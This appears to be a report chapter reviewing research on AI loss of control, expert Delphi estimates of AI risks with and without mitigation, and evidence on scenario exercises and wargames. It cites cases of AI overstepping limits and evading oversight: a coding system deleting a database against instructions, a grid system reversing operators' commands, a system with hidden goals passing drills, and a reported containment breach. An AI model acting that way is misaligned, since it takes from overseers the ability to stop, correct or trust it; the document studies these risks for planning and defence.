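Official definitions disagree about what counts as losing control of AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report covers only cases where systems are outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding system that wiped a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything. Read literally, only the European definition includes this case.

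Stix and colleagues, who wrote the playbook for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The main example is human extinction.

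The degree of loss of control depends on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the system and halting the damage it has already set off. For instance, switching off a system that had started an epidemic would not stop the epidemic.

To find the boundaries, the team reviewed 130 works and identified 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic cost. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion, which the team adapted from a threshold that American agencies used in 2011 for events of national importance. A formula converts costs into scores:

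score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62. Two invented cases show how the scale works:

- A supermarket chain's ordering agent exceeds its spending limit and buys $3 million of food that nobody wants. Staff withdraw its access the same afternoon. The score is 44, a deviation.
- A system that balances a regional electricity grid keeps reversing its operators' commands. Engineers have to disconnect it and run the grid by hand, and three weeks of blackouts cost $60 billion. The score is 73, a bounded loss of control.

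The scale has two axes, but Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both, so the persistence axis adds no information. If the ordering agent had instead placed small unwanted orders for two years because nobody could work out how to stop it, and the total was still $3 million, the incident would still score 44. But it would no longer meet the verbal definition of a deviation, because people couldn't easily contain it. The team recognises that severity and persistence can differ and recommends research on such cases.

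Cost is also a poor measure of permanent disempowerment. If AI systems made every important decision forever while the economy kept growing, people would lose control of their future without any economic loss. The playbook excludes human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for this method.

All 12 scenarios are above the $1.4 billion boundary, and the team infers that smaller events shouldn't count as loss of control. This is weak evidence, because people who write scenarios about AI risk naturally choose disasters. The boundary is still useful for deciding which events need a national response, as long as officials keep studying smaller events for warning signs.

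### Limiting what systems can do

Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system cause a loss of control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on three things that organisations can decide for themselves:

- The deployment context is the task together with the place where the system performs it. Transcribing a military archive is much less dangerous than selecting military targets.
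- Affordances are the means a system has to affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account.
- Permissions are what the system may do with those means. It might be allowed to read posts on a social media site but not to publish any.

The advice is to give a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and to check how a failure could spread to other systems. Some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be ruled out whatever the benefits. In the electricity case, the grid company would ask whether the system needed to operate switches or could advise the engineers who operate them.

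Stix and colleagues expect these limits to erode, because organisations can gain money or military advantage by giving capable systems more freedom. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault unrelated to the system's goals. They conclude that a loss of control would very probably happen eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction.

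That conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the risk stayed at an illustrative 1% a year, the chance of at least one loss of control in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%, and it would keep rising towards 100%. If better safeguards halved the yearly risk every ten years, the chance would never exceed about 18%. The definition of the vulnerable state also assumes part of the conclusion, because it covers only situations in which a trigger would be enough to cause disaster.

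The playbook's practical advice is sound whichever figure is used. It recommends rigorous testing before deployment, close monitoring, and emergency plans that people can carry out quickly.

### Losing control when no AI gains it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that most writers discuss losing control without defining control. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be things that would happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. A person who hopes to win the lottery isn't in control either, because luck isn't reliable.

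Whoever sets the goals, whether a person, a company or a whole society, needs four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them when circumstances change;
- a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- parts whose goals fit those of the whole, such as drivers who deliver a company's parcels instead of stealing them.

On this definition, people can lose control of something they depend on even if no AI system gains control of it. Courts are one of the examples, because fake evidence is easy to generate and hard to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that a court's experts can examine 200 disputed recordings a month and usually receive 150. AI tools then make forgery so easy that 1,000 arrive each month. The judges must either delay most cases or accept unexamined recordings, so the court can no longer reliably decide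 cases on genuine evidence. The AI tools have only done what their users asked, and none of them has power over the court.

One objection is that the dishonest litigants have gained the control the court lost. Some will win cases they should have lost, but if both sides submit forgeries, neither can count on winning. Even if the litigants have gained control, they are people, so the example still supports the argument.

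The breadth of the definition is a bigger problem. A flood of paper forgeries would have the same effect on the court, and an earthquake that keeps a delivery company's drivers off the road also takes away the company's control. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long existed. They insist on asking who has lost control and at what level. Without those answers, a reader would learn very little from a scenario in which "people lose control".

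It also helps to ask whether switching off the AI would solve the problem. It soon would in the court's case. Switching off the AI would not have been enough for Klarna, a payments company that cut staff after AI assistants took over two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna later started hiring again, admitting that it had gone too far. In another of the paper's examples, endoscopists became worse at detecting growths after continuous use of AI, and switching it off would not immediately restore their skill.

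The definition could also miss a gradual loss of control, because people can stay "in control" by lowering their ambitions. A population that left all politics and business to AI and wanted only to choose its own meals might still count as in control. Chin and colleagues' distinction between being in control in general and being in control of a particular goal offers a way to avoid this. An analyst can fix the goals in advance, such as replacing a government or keeping hospitals open, and check whether people can still achieve them.

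### Controllers, feedback and unsafe actions

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from safety engineering to examine how an organisation could lose control of AI. STAMP is a theory of accidents, and STPA is the procedure for using it to look for hazards. According to STAMP, safety problems arise when controls fail to keep a system within its safety limits, which can happen even if every part works as intended.

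A controller, which may be a person or a machine, gives orders, called control actions, to a process. The controller receives feedback about the process and interprets it using a process model, its own understanding of how the process works. The paper focuses on cases where the controller is human and the process includes an AI system.

Analysts using STPA first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why these might occur. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't take it when needed, takes it when it is harmful, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon.

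Barrett and colleagues try the method on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chat conversations and flag possible bomb threats. Suppose that duty officers are the controller, and that one of their control actions is to suspend the agent and have human readers take over. With details invented for illustration, the analysis might look like this:

| Unsafe control action | What happens | Possible cause |
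|---|---|---|
| Officers don't suspend the agent when they should | It misses threats written in new slang | Officers see only the conversations that it flags |
| Officers suspend it when they shouldn't | Threats go unread after one embarrassing false alarm | Officers think the agent is less accurate than it is |
| Officers suspend it too early | The agent stops before the readers start their shift | Nobody has practised the handover |
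| Officers end the suspension too soon | The agent returns with the same fault | The readers have a backlog, and nobody has tested the repair |

To address these failures, the agency could check a random sample of unflagged conversations, keep enough trained readers, and rehearse the handover. Better alignment would not be the main remedy, because none of these failures requires an agent with its own goals.

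The early suspension also counts against the claim in Stix and colleagues' playbook that a loss of control is implausible without misalignment or some other malfunction in the AI, because here the agent works perfectly until the officers turn it off. The damage would probably be far below $1.4 billion, though a badly timed handover on an electricity grid could cost much more. One could call the bad handover a malfunction too, but then the word would no longer point to a problem in the AI system.

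STPA doesn't give probabilities or guarantee that analysts will find every hazard. The study covers only a simple control structure in normal operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents, self-improving systems, and situations with no single controller, all of which are common in the more frightening scenarios. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether the method would work for AI far beyond human ability. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, the analysis could at least show designers that they shouldn't build it.

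### Dependence and resistance

Controls can weaken for years before anything goes wrong. Organisations become complacent when no accidents happen, and the people in charge may relax a safety rule even if they had only been lucky. They may also fail to notice that a process has changed.

Dependence on the AI makes this worse. At the intelligence agency, the human readers would probably move to other jobs once the agent was doing their work. A few years later, the officers could still suspend the agent, but nobody would be left to read the messages, so they might hesitate even when they knew they should suspend it. Barrett and colleagues describe the same reluctance when suspending an AI would cost a company revenue or cause public services to break down, and when decision-makers have staked their reputations on an AI project.

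Some writers apply this reasoning to whole societies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two of their scenarios. In one, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI gradually replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. In the other, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses.

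Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both scenarios are right to consider society as well as technology, but leave out how people would respond. The scenarios extend existing trends and include only feedback that makes the danger worse, so society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they think it will fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause political upheaval before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

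Some of the examples in Chin and colleagues' paper support this criticism, because a harmful trend provoked a response that worked against it. Klarna noticed its mistake and began to hire again. After AI-written surveys of research overwhelmed its moderators, a large archive of scientific papers began requiring computer science surveys to pass peer review first.

Defenders of the gradual scenarios can reply that people need bargaining power to resist, and that dependence on AI removes it. Workers can threaten to strike only while employers need them. Voters can demand that a government shut down its AI systems, but ministers will probably refuse if that would also close the hospitals. Klarna could change course because there were still people it could hire. A country that had stopped training such workers would need years to do the same, and a company that gave up AI while its competitors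 kept it might lose customers to them. Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which would make such a reversal harder.

This reply shows how opposition could fail, but not that it will be absent or too late. Jedlička's criticism therefore weakens any claim that present trends make gradual disempowerment the likely outcome. The criticism doesn't show that the future will be safer, since a violent conflict over AI would also be dangerous. A scenario of gradual loss should at least include when opposition begins and how dependent on AI people are by then.

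### Two dimensions in place of one

Scenario builders could use these ideas to replace a single control dimension with two, one for whether people can stop AI systems and one for whether they can do without them. Both dimensions should include persistence, which can be measured in time instead of money. They should exclude severity, because a scenario that assumes a disaster can't provide evidence about what causes one.

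The analyst also has to specify whose control is in question and over what. For AI systems that run a country's electricity grid, the conditions might be:

| Dimension | Condition | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Can operators stop or correct the systems? | Promptly | The systems respond within a time limit that the operators set in advance |
| | With difficulty | The systems respond late, or only after engineers disconnect other equipment |
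| | No | The systems keep running after the operators have tried everything in their plans |
| Can people do without the systems? | Yes | Existing staff maintain a normal supply without them |
| | After rebuilding | The supply falls, but new staff and equipment restore it within a year |
| | No | The supply is still below normal after a year |

The one-year limit is arbitrary, but two observers who used it would usually reach the same answer. All nine combinations are possible, and they require different preparations. If operators can stop the systems promptly but the country can't manage without them, the government should pay for trained staff and manual equipment. If operators can't stop the systems promptly but staff could run the grid without them, emergency plans and limits on access are more urgent.

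The court with too many forgeries fits neither dimension, because its problem comes from how other people use AI. Covering this case requires a separate dimension for resistance to misuse, which the British set combines with control in its security score.

Most of the evidence would come from drills and real incidents. If there have been none, the observer should record "untested" rather than assume the systems would stop. Drills can mislead, since a system with hidden goals, like the one in the British scenario *Take-Off*, might obey every practice order. Scenario writers can record both what the operators see and what the system would do in an emergency, but real officials have only the drills. They should therefore treat a good record as stronger evidence that procedures are fast enough and staff are trained than that the system has no hidden goals.

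## Expert estimates of AI risk with and without mitigation

To find out how far it can change an AI pathway, a government needs two estimates of the same risk, one for a future in which people act and one for a future in which they don't. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland collected such pairs from 272 experts in late 2025. They published the results in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged 24 risks in two futures:

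- Business as usual: organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures aimed at AI.
- Pragmatic mitigation: they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks from AI.

The gap between the two answers is a direct estimate of differential risk, because only the actions of organisations and governments are meant to change. Neither the British scenarios, which differ in several dimensions at once, nor the 2022 survey can provide such an estimate.

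### Three rounds of questions

In the Delphi method, a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, the organisers show members how the others answered and why, without names, and members may revise their answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague. Exchanging reasons can also clear up disagreements caused only by different readings of a definition. Olaf Helmer helped pioneer Delphi and later worked on cross-impact methods.

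The research team emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people invited in these two ways, 163 completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Participants came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Only 4% of those who gave their type of employer worked for a leading AI company.

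The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts estimated probabilities only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of people assessing each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Specialists understand a risk better than outsiders, but they may have chosen their field because the risk worried them.

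### What counted as a catastrophe

For each risk and each future, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was between late 2025 and late 2030. The scale defined the levels for ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Three of them show how it worked:

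| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
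| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

According to MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, experts had to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm. A loss of $100 billion that killed nobody therefore counted as a catastrophe. The experts' one-in-five figure includes such purely financial disasters, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported it as the chance of harm "that could kill millions".

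A loss of $50 billion falls into a gap in the scale, being too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The team created this gap when it raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion, which people testing the survey had found too low. Harms at the same level may also differ in severity from one area to another. The team concedes that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

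It was also unclear whether a catastrophe had to be a single event. In written comments on discrimination and false information, the threshold was $20 billion a year, apparently $100 billion divided by five. Anyone who added up ordinary losses this way would reach the "catastrophic" threshold much sooner than someone who imagined one disaster.

### The estimates for both futures

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years. The table shows the average estimates for eight risks. The business-as-usual figure for environmental harm and the mitigation figure for false information come from PPC Land, a trade publication.

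| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether they cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems.

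Five risks stay above 10% with mitigation: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. The team calls 10% a reference level, not an objective threshold. The cutoff shouldn't be given much weight, because misalignment falls only about one percentage point below it and the estimates are uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation under business as usual runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

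All 24 risks stay above 5% with mitigation. The form may have contributed to this, since a person dividing 100 points among five boxes may put five points in the last box, where a forecaster would have put one or none. One of the 24 risks is the welfare of AI systems, which the scale could not measure because none of its ten areas covers harm to an AI. The team left that risk out of its main charts.

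The experts' averages for catastrophe also produce a different order from their averages for severity. To calculate average severity, the team numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and weighted each by its probability. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the five levels have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Multiplying each probability by the number of its level and adding up the results gives:

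0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 2.55

A risk can have a high average severity because severe harm is likely, even if catastrophe is unlikely. False information ranks fifth, with 3.44, but has a lower probability of catastrophe than environmental harm or misalignment. Axios presented the five risks with the highest average severity as the five most probable catastrophes, so it included false information and left out environmental harm.

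### Which risks fall most

The absolute fall is the number of percentage points that mitigation removes. The relative fall is the share of the original risk that it removes. For weapons and cyberattacks:

absolute fall = 21 − 12 = 9 percentage points

relative fall = 9 ÷ 21 = 43%

| Risk | Absolute fall in points | Rank | Relative fall | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 9.6 | 1 | 58% | 1 |
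| Dangerous capabilities | 9.5 | 2 | 44% | 4 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 9 | 3 | 43% | 5 |
| Misalignment | 8 | 4 | 47% | 2 |
| Power centralisation | 7 | 5 | 39% | 6 |
| False information | 5.8 | 6 | 45% | 3 |
| Environmental harm | 5 | 7 | 29% | 7 |

The two rankings differ most for false information, which is sixth by absolute fall but third by relative fall because its estimate without mitigation was already low. Dangerous capabilities and weapons each rank two places lower by relative fall than by absolute fall. The mitigation figures are rounded, so the four risks with relative falls between 43% and 47% could easily change places, but competitive dynamics would still rank first by relative fall and environmental harm last.

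A government that wants to prevent as many catastrophes as possible should care about the absolute fall. The relative fall is a better guide to how well a risk responds to effort, because it accounts for different starting points. But it can't separate two other explanations that the team suggests for the larger falls. Experts may think some risks are easier to reduce, or they may know of measures already under way.

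The 58% fall for competitive dynamics looks surprisingly optimistic, since a race is hard to stop. Much of it is probably due to the wording of the question, which assumes that organisations and governments in the mitigation future make an effort. A race is dangerous largely because it discourages that effort, so the question assumes away part of the problem, and the figure doesn't show that ending a race would be easy.

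The experts also expected considerable harm short of catastrophe even with mitigation. Mitigation lowered their average severity ratings by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk, so the rating for dangerous capabilities would drop from 3.49 to roughly 3, which is still "substantial".

### An unspecified package of measures

The team kept its description of pragmatic mitigation short because it worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence the answers without meaning much to the experts. As a result, one expert could have imagined compulsory licences for powerful models while another imagined voluntary testing. Six people who tried out the survey took the phrase to mean realistic measures for the near future, but that still covers a wide range of policies.

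Because the experts assessed the measures together, nobody can attribute the nine-point fall for weapons and cyberattacks to any one measure. A ministry choosing between stronger protection against model theft and better filters for dangerous requests would need expert estimates for each separately, and for both together in case their effects overlap. The team recommends another Delphi study to compare mitigations.

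The experts were asked what would happen if people attempted mitigation, but some may not have accepted that premise. One wrote that false information keeps certain governments in power, so states won't give companies a reason to act against it. That is a good argument against expecting mitigation, but it doesn't answer the question. If many experts reasoned this way, the published reductions in risk understate what mitigation would achieve.

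The estimates also leave unclear how much of the risk AI adds. Vasco Grilo, a reader of Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not just AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, experts might be associating AI with dangers that already existed. One panel member similarly asked whether to count all the harm from a biased medical test or only the harm beyond what the likely alternative would cause.

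Grilo's objection affects the absolute fall less than it affects the estimates. Suppose that six of the 21 points for weapons and cyberattacks would exist without AI, and that mitigation aimed at AI does not change them. The fall is still nine points, because both figures include the same six. The relative fall of 43% would be too low, however, because mitigation would remove nine of the 15 points that AI adds, or 60%.

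### Agreement, accuracy and addition

Experts' answers may move closer together over three rounds because people have heard better arguments, or because they have heard the same bad argument or moved towards the average. The survey form also filled in each person's earlier answers, so keeping them took the least work. The team didn't test the severity estimates for consensus, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the averages may hide large differences.

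The panel members were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. The team notes that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. It found the panel's estimates consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that is a loose standard, because 2% is within an order of magnitude of 20%.

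The experts also answered before the events of 2026. In July, for example, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that, they might have given different figures for both futures.

The probabilities for separate risks can't be added to get an overall probability. The seven precise or nearly precise business-as-usual figures in the table add up to about 124%. The categories overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could belong to both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The risks also influence each other. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

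If the seven averages were correct, the probability of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5% to 100%. It would be 21.5% if the other catastrophes happened only together with the most likely one. Narrowing this range would require the conditional probabilities that fault trees and Bayesian networks use. The reductions in risk with mitigation can't be added either, because a measure that slowed the race could account for part of the reduction in several other risks.

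### Who could bring about the safer future

The experts also rated seven kinds of actor for responsibility and vulnerability. For nearly all the risks, they gave the highest responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies), typically with a median of 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, as the most vulnerable. Affected stakeholders got only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Of the 14 economic sectors in the survey, the experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable overall.

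Responsibility is an imperfect measure of influence over the pathway. The experts gave a single score that covered an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. A 5 for governments could therefore mean that they ought to act even if they lack the skills or power.

The companies that supply computing power and data may have more influence than their comparatively low responsibility ratings suggest. By Sandberg's tests, the large, visible data centres used to train the most capable models are a good place to apply restrictions. One panel member pointed out that these suppliers also decide which models and safeguards to offer their customers, and at what price. The survey grouped suppliers of data and computing power together, although data suppliers could do much less to stop a dangerous training run.

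An organisation's influence also varies by risk. On privacy, one expert gave the main responsibility to organisations that deploy AI, because they decide what personal information to send to a model and how long to keep it. A hospital, for example, could reduce privacy risk by changing its own rules, but it could do little about an arms race.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough and that AI needs enforceable rules. The ratings don't establish this, because the survey didn't compare voluntary measures with compulsory ones. The better argument is that developers have too little incentive to act voluntarily, since one that slows down to make its systems safer bears the loss itself while most of the benefit goes to other people.

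Governments could correct those incentives, but the competition that discourages developers from being careful also gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules. The mitigation future depends most on developers and governments, and they could therefore fail together. The survey asked what would happen if they made an effort, but not how likely that was.

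## What scenario exercises do to judgement and planning

Experts in the Delphi study could revise their estimates after reading other people's reasons. In a scenario exercise, people work through whole futures, and organisers hope this will improve their judgement and planning. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Thinking about many futures can make people less overconfident, but it can also lead them to overestimate how likely each future is.

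### When every future looks likely

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. According to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each expert rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10. If exactly one of the three must happen, the ratings should add up to 10.

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* mainly found that open-minded experts predict better than those who rely on one big theory. Tetlock also tested the methods of scenario consultants, who encourage clients to "stretch their conceptions of the possible" and write a full story about what could lead to each future. Experts who considered detailed alternatives gave them probabilities that added up to more than one. Econlib (2006) describes this result as an exception to the main finding, and CXO Advisory, an investment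 research site, lists this confusion as the danger of being open-minded.

The error matters for planning because an official who gives three incompatible futures a 50% chance each will want to spend too much preparing for at least one of them.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers an explanation. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself. Each description has a certain support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind:

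judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

People usually judge a detailed description to be more likely than a vague one, even when both cover the same events. "Anything else" is about as vague as a description can get, so people tend to give it too little weight.

Suppose AI progress can be slow, continued or rapid, and each has a support of 4. A consistent person who is asked about slow progress would give the alternative 4 + 4 = 8 and answer 4 ÷ 12 = 33%. But "some other pace" brings less to mind than the two separate descriptions, so its support might be only 6. If a detailed story then raises the support for each pace from 4 to 6, and "some other pace" stays at 6, the answers are:

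before the stories: 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 40% for each pace, 120% in total

after the stories: 6 ÷ (6 + 6) = 50% for each pace, 150% in total

Support theory could also explain some of the excess in the timeline ratings that Kilian and colleagues collected, although their survey wasn't designed to test this.

Asking people to divide 100 points among the futures, as the MIT team did with levels of harm, keeps the total at 100% but doesn't remove the bias towards futures described in detail. For example, three futures might each get 40% when judged separately, but rapid progress might get 50% if it alone has a detailed story. When the three estimates are rescaled to total 100%, rapid progress gets 38% instead of 33%, even if the story contained no new evidence about how fast AI will improve. Organisers can limit this effect by describing every future, including the dull ones, in similar detail.

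Splitting a possibility into alternatives therefore tends to raise its estimated probability, whereas splitting it into a chain of stages, as Carlsmith did, can lower it.

### When scenarios help

Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, found that people gave wider confidence ranges after working with scenarios. A 90% confidence range, for example, is one that a person is 90% sure contains the answer. Most people's ranges are too narrow. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will take over most programming between 2027 and 2030 might extend the range to 2036 after thinking about what could slow it down. The wider range is an improvement only if the first was too narrow, since ranges a century wide would rarely be wrong but would be useless.

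Schoemaker's and Tetlock's findings are compatible. In both cases, scenarios made people less willing to rule things out, which helps when they estimate a single range but causes errors when they assign several probabilities that must add up to 100%.

A later experiment measured accuracy directly. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe a two-year contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Tetlock was one of the researchers. Participants estimated the chances of events such as the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. In the first year, the team randomly assigned 1,593 people to different conditions. Some received no training, and others got about 45 minutes of one of two kinds:

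- Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against probabilities that add up to more than one.
- Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

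| Forecasters | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Working alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Working alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Overall, people with scenario training predicted better than those with no training, and people with probability training did better still. The team dropped scenario training in the second year. In these groups, scenario training seems to have helped mostly in the first week, when forecasters knew least, and not in the middle of the period. The paper doesn't report a separate test of that pattern, so it may be due to chance.

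This is good evidence that a short course in scenario thinking can improve forecasts. It is weaker evidence about AI exercises, in which people usually discuss a few ready-made stories for a day. The course warned against the error Tetlock had found, and most exercises probably don't. The questions also stayed open for an average of 102 days, while AI scenarios usually look several years ahead. An organiser who wants probabilities from participants should at least add the 45 minutes of probability training.

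### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Many AI exercises aim to show people how a future might unfold, without asking them for probabilities. Intelligence Rising, for example, is a role-play about a race to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though games at conferences had up to 60. The groups came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities, among other places. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

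The players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and one large technology company from each country. Each turn covers two years. In each turn, a team invents two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, and it can keep either secret. All teams commit before they learn what the others are doing. A facilitator then works out the results, often with dice, considering each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power.

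Research follows a fixed tree of technologies that ends in "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll usually determines whether that system is safe.

Theft of research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the final technology in the same turn, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and somebody usually cheated. Games tended to end better when governments coordinated or players paused development before AGI.

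These findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They had written notes on only 17 of the 43 games, so most of their results are "often" or "usually" instead of counts. The rules also encouraged several of the results:

| What happened | Which rule encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Governments reacted too late | Companies race ahead by design unless governments act early, and each team has only two policy actions per turn |
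| American policy changed abruptly | The American government faces an election every second turn, partly decided by dice |
| China took control of its companies more easily | American attempts at nationalisation have to pass extra checks |
| Parties to a treaty cheated | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply |
| Teams competed for researchers and computing power | These resources determine how quickly a team's research advances |

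The designers had reasons for these rules. They point out, for example, that governments took decades to regulate cars properly and more than ten years to start on social media. But that history is the evidence that governments react slowly, and the game only illustrates it. The evidence for the speed of AI progress also comes from outside the game. The designers deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected, to surprise the players, and later found that real progress had been about that fast.

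The choices players made freely are more informative. The teams playing China and its technology company spent most of their turns planning together, although nobody had told them to. No team ever delayed releasing the final technology because of imminent safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the risks. The game does reward winning, though, and players don't have to live in the world they create. Their choices show that, at least in a game, people who understand a danger may still accept it when rivals are close behind.

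The facilitators also found that players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. Most players came from Europe or the United States, so this is mainly evidence of how Westerners interested in AI imagine the Chinese government.

Researchers could separate the effects of the rules from those of the players by changing one rule at a time and randomly assigning groups to the two versions. A partial comparison may already be possible, because in 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that reflects newer research on how to govern advanced AI, and they left games with it out of the 43 games. If government teams acted earlier in those games, part of their slowness in the older version probably came from a lack of ready ideas.

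Running the games made the facilitators much more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They may have learned something real about how races escalate. But support theory suggests that war may instead seem more likely to them because seeing it break out in game after game has made it easier to imagine. Their proposal that rivals should guarantee each other's independence before anyone wins still deserves study, because fear of domination is a believable motive for an attack.

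### A workshop in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the preparation and discussions in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

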